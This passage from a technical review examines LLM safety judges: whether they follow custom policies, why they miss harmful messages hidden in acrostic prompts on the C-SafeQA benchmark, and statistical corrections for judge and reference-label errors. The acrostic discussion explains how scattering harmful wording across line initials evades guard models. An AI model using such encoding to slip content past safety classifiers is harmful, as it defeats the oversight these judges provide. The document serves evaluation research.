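- Any mention of a risk category became unsafe, even a neutral request for information.
- Mentions of ball sports became unsafe and everything else became safe.

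Removing the ordinary policy changed the judges' average accuracy by at most two percentage points, which suggests that the policy was close to the standard they already applied. High agreement with human labels on a benchmark with a conventional policy therefore may not show that the judges used the policy.

Under the two modified safety policies, more than 15% of the verdicts on a set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Even if every change was correct, roughly 10% of the verdicts still followed the old standard. Accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

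The judges could usually follow an unfamiliar rule when it did not conflict with their training. Most made no mistakes when they applied the ball-sports policy to requests about sport. When the requests were harmful in the ordinary sense but safe under this policy, the Claude models and a small model, Tiny Aya, got between 15% and 45% of them wrong. Two of the guard models also did badly.

In a further experiment, Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but removed every reference to safety and asked the judges to sort requests into classes 1 and 2. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the modified policies, though still fewer than they should have. Because the rules were the same, a failure to understand them cannot explain most of the earlier result. The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to make the models apply a standard they learned in training.

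The size of this problem depends on the judge and the policy. The judges that Weng and colleagues tested changed many more verdicts when a policy became more lenient, but the policy's wording included which verdict to favor when in doubt. Alloula and colleagues found that some judges were consistently easier to steer than others, and that accuracy under an ordinary policy did not predict which ones. A team that picks its reference judges by their agreement with human labels could therefore choose judges that follow the team's own policy badly.

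This is more serious for a policy-grounded benchmark than an ordinary loss of accuracy. A policy is written largely to settle cases that people or models would otherwise decide differently. If the reference judges all apply the same standard of their own instead of the policy, they will agree with one another even where the policy requires a different answer. Their wrong labels will then go into the unanimous tier, which experts review least.

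C-SafeQA's rule on translation could produce such cases. Three judges could all have voted safe if they classed translating the sentence in praise of smoking as harmless. The label in the example follows the policy, but the published record does not show whether the reference judges or an expert chose it.

A team can test whether its reference judges follow its policy before using them to label anything. It could write a few hundred examples on which the policy departs from ordinary safety standards, have experts label them, and see how often the judges give the answer the policy requires. Running the judges again without the policy would show whether it affects their verdicts. The team could also replace "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral class names and have an expert review every response whose label changes.

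### Two readings of the acrostic results

The acrostic prompts in C-SafeQA show how difficult it can be to tell a shared error from a faulty reference. The model has to extract a message hidden in first characters (Acrostic Answer Extraction) or write lines that hide one (Acrostic Generation). Yang and colleagues report these results for the seven tested judges:

| Transformation | Labelled safe | Labelled unsafe | Disputed | Recall of the seven judges |
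|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acrostic Answer Extraction | 96 | 976 | 4 | 1.33% to 26.43% |
| Acrostic Generation | 324 | 746 | 6 | 0.67% to 13.81% |

The two transformations account for 6% of the responses to transformed prompts but 24% of those labelled unsafe, so they have a large effect on the judges' overall scores. YuFeng-XGuard's published recall is 63.5%, but it would be between 77% and 84% without the acrostics. If all 1,722 acrostic responses labelled unsafe were safe, the overall unsafe rate of the four answering models would fall from 19.0% to 14.4%.

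The judges may be missing the hidden message. Yang and colleagues suggest that an acrostic scatters the harmful wording across several lines, so a judge that relies on nearby words does not detect it. They add that their experiment does not isolate this cause. The reference judges are larger models, and the labelling process linked every response to a known risk point, so they may have been much better able to identify the harmful content.

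PolyGuard's results fit this explanation. It flags 69% of the safe responses to transformed prompts but finds at most 26% of the violations in either acrostic group. If alarming wording in the prompt usually triggers its flags, hiding that wording would leave little to trigger them. This is evidence that the judges do not detect the message, but it does not show that the message breaks the policy.

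The reference labels may instead be too strict. A response to an extraction prompt may be only a short phrase, with no instructions or argument, and a labeller who already knows the associated risk could read more into it than it contains. In Acrostic Generation, a model might misspell the phrase or complete only part of it, and a reference judge might still label the response unsafe because of the request in the prompt. Three reference judges given the same risk point could easily all make this mistake.

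Each reading could be true of some responses, and both could be true of the same response. For example, a judge can miss a hidden phrase that the policy permits, and so reach the correct label without understanding the response. The judges' low recall does not distinguish these cases. Neither does the high share of responses labelled unsafe, which could result from an effective attack or from strict labelling.

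An audit could separate them by testing separately whether a judge sees the message and whether the message is a violation. It could take 150 random responses labelled unsafe from each transformation, and the 420 labelled safe. A program would extract the first characters, and a person would check the result and write the message out in plain text. Safety experts would then label each response with its message visible, without seeing the reference label, the judges' verdicts or one another's answers, and would cite the rule behind each decision. With 150 responses per transformation, the margin of error for the share of unsafe labels that experts overturn would be at most eight percentage points.

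The tested judges would also label the responses again with the message written out. Alloula and colleagues give some reason to think the judges would use it. Explaining new slang to their judges raised the average F1 score by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations made little difference. The audit could use the same control by giving the judges a message from a different response. For a response labeled unsafe in the reference but originally labeled safe by a judge, the possible results would be as follows.

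| Experts' label | Judge's verdict with the message visible | Most likely explanation of the original conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The judge did not see the hidden message |
| Unsafe | Safe | The judge applies a more lenient standard or misreads the message |
| Safe | Safe | The reference label is too strict |
| Safe | Unsafe | The reference label is too strict, and the judge passed the response only because it missed the message |

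Outsiders could begin this work with the existing release by extracting the messages, checking whether each response spells out the requested phrase, and running the judges again. They could not do the experts' part with the same authority, because the policy is private.

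## Statistical corrections for errors in judges and in reference labels

An audit like the one proposed for the acrostics finds individual wrong labels, but statistics can sometimes correct a total without identifying them. If a team knows how often a judge misses violations and how often it raises false alarms, it can estimate how many of a model's responses are unsafe.

A team might want to correct a model's unsafe rate for errors by the judge that graded its responses, or correct the judge's measured recall and false positive rate for errors in the reference labels. The algebra is similar, but the second correction is harder because the errors are in the standard used to evaluate the judge.

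### From flagged responses to an unsafe rate

If a judge has recall $s$, false positive rate $f$ and Youden's J of $s - f$, it flags a model with unsafe rate $x$ at the rate $y = f + Jx$. Solving for $x$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$
x = \frac{y - f}{J} .
$$

Suppose a judge with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 1,700 of a model's 10,000 responses, a raw rate of 17%. The corrected estimate of the model's unsafe rate is (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70, or 10%. About 900 of the flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed about 200 violations. With this judge, the raw rate is too high when a model's true unsafe rate is below one third and too low when it is above one third.

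The team has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from a calibration set, in which each item has both a human label and the judge's label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for the uncertainty in both rates. Their positive class is "correct", so the version here is rewritten with unsafe as positive. With $n$ graded responses and a calibration set of $m_u$ unsafe and $m_s$ safe items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

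$$
\frac{1.96}{J}\sqrt{\frac{y(1-y)}{n} + \frac{x^2 s(1-s)}{m_u} + \frac{(1-x)^2 f(1-f)}{m_s}} .
$$

The full method also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each rate, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. With 100 unsafe and 100 safe calibration items, the interval in the example runs from 0.4% to 16.6%. The raw rate of 17% has a margin of only 0.7 points, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's errors, and the resulting interval excludes the true rate.

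In Lee and colleagues' simulations with 200 calibration items, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few rates where false alarms and misses canceled out.

### How many calibration items a team needs

Lee and colleagues report that, in one setting, about 200 calibration items are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1, or ten percentage points. Their judge catches 70% of unsafe responses, wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and flags 70% of a very large test set. The corrected unsafe rate is therefore 100%, and the interval is unusually short because the part above 100% is cut off. Their formula gives a length of about 0.13 with 100 safe and 100 unsafe calibration items, and just under 0.1 with 200 of each, so the reported figure may be the number of items per label. If the same judge had flagged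 half the test set, the interval with 100 items of each kind would have been 0.21 long.

When violations are rare, the calibration set should contain more safe items than unsafe ones, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten items of each kind, then using the judge's error rates on them to decide how to divide the rest. In the example with a 10% unsafe rate, their rule would give about 155 safe and 45 unsafe items, which shortens the interval by nearly a fifth.

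Experts may have to read far more responses than the calibration set contains to find enough unsafe ones. At an unsafe rate of 10%, they would have to read about 1,000 random responses to find 100 violations. By then they would know the unsafe rate to within 1.9 percentage points without using the judge. Looking for violations only among the responses that the judge flagged would be quicker, but those responses can't be used to estimate the judge's recall because they exclude every violation it missed.

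Choi and colleagues found that calibrating a judge often takes more human labels than a direct audit. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses saves labels only if it is right about 85% of the time when half the responses are unsafe, or about 93% of the time when a tenth are. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Calibrating YuFeng-XGuard would take about three times as many expert labels as a direct estimate, given its published scores on C-SafeQA.

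Calibration is therefore most attractive when a team can use it more than once, for instance to grade each new version of a model.

### Testing a model against a safety limit

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a model's unsafe rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into a threshold for the rate of flagged responses. For a limit of 5% and the judge in the example, the threshold is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 13.5%. They then lower it to allow for errors in the calibration, so that the test rarely passes a model that exceeds the limit.

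This allowance can make the test impossible to pass reliably. With 200 random calibration items, 20 of them unsafe, the threshold falls to about 9.9%. The judge would flag about 10% of the responses from a perfectly safe model, so even that model would fail about half the time. With 1,000 calibration items, the threshold is 11.8%, and a model with an unsafe rate of 2.6% would pass about half the time. Reading 200 random responses and finding four or fewer violations would also show, at the 5% significance level, that a model is below the limit, so the judge adds nothing here unless its error rates are already known precisely.

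### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's total without estimating its recall or false positive rate. Experts label a random sample of the responses the judge has graded, and the team adds the average difference between the two sets of labels to the judge's overall rate:

$$
\text{estimate} = \text{judge's rate on all responses} + \text{average of (expert label} - \text{judge label)} ,
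$$

with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Suppose experts read 200 random responses from the earlier example and label 20 unsafe, while the judge flags 34 of them. The average difference is −14/200, or −7 points, so the estimate is 17% − 7% = 10%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the violation rate that experts found in the sample and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. If the judge flagged 20% of the sample but only 17% of all responses, the sample probably contains too many violations, so PPI++ lowers the experts' rate by a fraction of the three-point gap. It chooses the fraction that minimises the expected error, which is near zero when the judge is little better than chance.

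The table compares the methods on the invented example. Each uses the same 200 random expert labels.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---:|
| Expert labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 points |

The basic form of prediction-powered inference is slightly worse here than ignoring the judge, because the judge's many false alarms add more noise than its extra judgments remove. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the basic form beats Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the judge is imperfect and the labelled items are drawn at random from the same data.

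They also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the human labels for calibration. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen. However, each calibration set held only about 41 to 49 human labels, and the usual formula gives a width of at most 0.26 for those labels alone, so these judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have contributed little.

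Prediction-powered inference strictly requires a random draw. If a team took its 200 labels from an old collection that was half unsafe, the judge would flag 45% of them, and the method would add five points instead of subtracting seven. The estimate would be 22%, more than twice the true rate of 10%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 10%, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, because it relies only on the judge's recall and false positive rate being the same in both sets. That makes reusing an old calibration tempting.

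### Reusing one calibration for several models

A judge may find one model's mistakes easier to recognise than another's. If a team calibrates a judge on model B and then uses it to grade model A, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for A will be wrong by

$$
\frac{x_A\,(s_A - s_B) + (1 - x_A)\,(f_A - f_B)}{J_B} ,
$$

where the subscripts show which model's responses each rate describes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives an equivalent formula and stresses the division by J. Suppose model A is unsafe 10% of the time and the judge's false positive rate is two points higher on A than on B. The estimate for A is then 2.6 points too high if J is 0.7, and nine points too high if J is 0.2.

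Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. On biology questions, the judge's J was 0.094 for Gemma 3 and 0.382 for Qwen 2.5. Gemma's actual accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
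|---|---:|---:|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The reused calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, and the true difference lay well outside the interval. The raw scores had already put the two models in the wrong order, and the correction widened the gap. When both models share a calibration, the correction divides the raw difference between them by J. This enlarges the gap but cannot change which model comes out ahead, except when an estimate is cut off at 0% or 100%.

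The judge rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but 1% of Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the cause may lie in the responses. Some perhaps contained too little reasoning once the final answer was removed. A safety judge could make the same error on responses from a model that writes in an unusual style.

PPI++ identified the right leader but overestimated its lead, and the interval narrowly missed the true value. The miss could be bad luck, since even a valid 95% interval misses about one time in twenty and these results come from a single split of the questions.

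Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between models with an interval, before sharing a calibration. A large difference is a good reason not to share one, but a small difference does not make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Anyone could compute each judge's J separately for the four models in C-SafeQA, though errors in the reference labels could affect the results.

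### Bounds on a judge's errors

A team can assume limits on a judge's error rates instead of exact values. Suppose the judge that flagged 17% of responses has a recall between 70% and 90% and a false positive rate between 8% and 12%. The lowest unsafe rate consistent with these limits is (0.17 − 0.12)/(0.90 − 0.12), or 6.4%, and the highest is (0.17 − 0.08)/(0.70 − 0.08), or 14.5%. This range is wide, but it contains the true unsafe rate if the limits are correct, apart from the small sampling error in the 17%.

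*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on the judge's error rates to produce a single estimate. The method finds the unsafe rate, recall and false positive rate that best explain all the labels, considering only error rates within the limits. This prevents a few unusual human labels from pushing the estimate towards implausible error rates for the judge.

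Shen and colleagues derive the limits in their experiments from the human-labelled sample, so their method still needs that sample. If the judge caught 16 of 20 violations and flagged 18 of 180 safe responses, their default 75% limits would be about 67% to 87% for recall and 8% to 13% for the false positive rate. Such 75% limits exclude the true value about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce random error, and acknowledge that their theory does not cover using the same labels twice.

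On a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, the method reduced mean squared error by around 9% compared with leading alternatives, making the typical error about 5% smaller. Setting separate limits for the judge's higher-confidence and lower-confidence verdicts reduced mean squared error by over 30% when labels were scarce.

Bounds from an earlier project or a developer's report would reduce the number of labels needed, but they would carry the same risk as a reused calibration. Shen and colleagues show theoretically that fixing the error rates at wrong values leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. At an unsafe rate of 10%, a one-point error in the false positive rate biases the estimate nine times as much as a one-point error in recall.

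### Removing known human errors from a judge's score

Expert mistakes carry over into all of these corrections, as they do into an audit. If experts catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of safe responses, a model that gives unsafe responses 10% of the time will appear to do so 10.8% of the time, even if the judge's errors are corrected perfectly.

The same human errors distort the judge's own scores. If a team knows the human readers' recall $a$ and false positive rate $g$, and the judge's errors are independent of theirs given the true label, it can remove the distortion. Let $h$ be the share of responses the humans label unsafe, $y$ the share the judge flags, and $r$ the share that both call unsafe. Then

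$$
\text{true recall} = \frac{r - g\,y}{h - g}, \qquad
\text{true false positive rate} = \frac{a\,y - r}{a - h} .
$$

In the recall formula, $gy$ removes the agreements that human false alarms would produce, and $g$ removes the unsafe labels they would produce. The formulas for $u$ and $v$ in the section on theory and simulation lead to the same answer, but the recall formula here uses the readers' own error rates, which depend less on how common violations are.

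Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, and one human reader labels each response with the error rates above. The readers call 1,080 responses unsafe, and the judge flags 1,700, including 738 that the readers also call unsafe. The judge's measured recall is 738/1,080, or 68.3%. The formula gives (738 − 34)/(1,080 − 200) = 80%, which is the judge's true recall. Correction also lowers the judge's false positive rate from a measured 10.8% to the true 10%.

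The result depends heavily on the value assumed for $g$. The team would estimate the judge's recall at 73.6% if it believed that the readers wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, and at 88.1% if it believed they wrongly flagged 3%. Measuring a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 safe responses whose correct labels are already certain.

Errors that the judge shares with the readers are more damaging. Suppose the judge also flags all 180 safe responses that the readers wrongly called unsafe, while its true recall and false positive rate stay the same. The two now agree on 900 unsafe labels, and measured recall is 83.3%. The correction raises it to 98.4%, so the error grows from three percentage points to 18. This happens because the formula attributes only 18 of those 180 agreements to chance and counts the other 162 as violations that the judge correctly found.

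### Latent-class models

If the raters' error rates are unknown, a team can try the latent-class models that medical statisticians use for diagnostic tests. These models treat the true label as a hidden category. A typical procedure starts from the majority vote, estimates how often each rater disagrees with it, gives more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and repeats until the estimates settle.

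The method needs at least three raters when all the responses come from one population. The unknowns are two error rates for each rater and the share of unsafe responses, which makes seven for three raters. Three raters' votes can form eight patterns, and because the shares of these patterns add up to one, they provide seven independent numbers. That is just enough to solve for the unknowns if the raters' errors are independent given the true label, but not enough to test that assumption. With a fourth rater, there are fifteen independent numbers and nine unknowns, so the team can at least check whether the model fits.

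The method can fail completely when two raters make the same errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are unsafe. Two judges always give identical labels, flagging 150 of the unsafe responses and 50 of the safe ones. An expert, working independently, flags 90% of the unsafe responses and 2% of the safe ones.

| Rater | True recall | True false positive rate | Recall in the model | False positive rate in the model |
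|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each judge | 75% | 6.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Expert | 90% | 2% | 68% | 7.5% |

The model estimates that the two judges are perfect because they never disagree with each other, and it counts the expert as wrong whenever the expert disagrees with them. With 100,000 responses in the same proportions, the model would give the same wrong answer with a much narrower interval.

Real judges are not exact copies of each other, and moderate overlap in their errors does less harm, but the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested shared many of their errors. With three raters, the votes cannot determine the extra unknowns that come from allowing two raters' errors to be correlated. With more raters, different assumptions about which raters share errors may fit the votes about equally well but give different error rates.

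The hidden category may also be the wrong one, because the model fits whatever division best explains the votes. If most raters apply their own idea of safety, as the judges in the experiments by Alloula and colleagues often did, the hidden category may reflect that idea instead of the written policy.

### What a random expert sample makes unnecessary

A random audit can correct a judge's score without assuming independence, because it shows directly which mistakes the judge and the reference labels have in common. Take the case with 180 shared false alarms, and suppose a careful expert panel rereads a random 2,000 of the 10,000 responses. Among the labels it overturns, the panel would find about 36 safe responses labelled unsafe, all flagged by the judge, and about 20 violations labelled safe, of which the judge flagged 16. Each audited response represents five, so the corrected recall is

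$$
\frac{900 - 180 + 80}{1{,}080 - 180 + 100} = 80\% .
$$

This applies prediction-powered inference to the reference labels instead of the judge's labels. The margin of error is about two points, compared with five if the team used only the 2,000 audited responses. The margin shrinks more than in the earlier examples because reference labels of this quality are much more accurate than the judge.

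| Correction | Expert labels it needs | What the team has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of the responses in question | The experts are right |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | Safe and unsafe examples from that model, chosen without using the judge's output | The experts are right, and the examples are typical of their kind |
| Rogan-Gladen, reused | None from the new model | The judge's error rates are the same on both models |
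| Bounds from outside the data | None | The true error rates lie within the bounds |
| Known human error rates | None beyond the existing labels | The rates are accurate, and the judge's errors are independent of the humans' |
| Latent-class model | None that anyone must trust | All raters' errors are independent, and the hidden category matches the policy |

A team with access to experts should normally pay for the random sample and use prediction-powered inference, preferably PPI++. Without such a sample, bounds are the most defensible choice because readers can see how the answer changes with the assumption. Latent-class models are better for finding raters or responses to re-examine than for certifying a judge.
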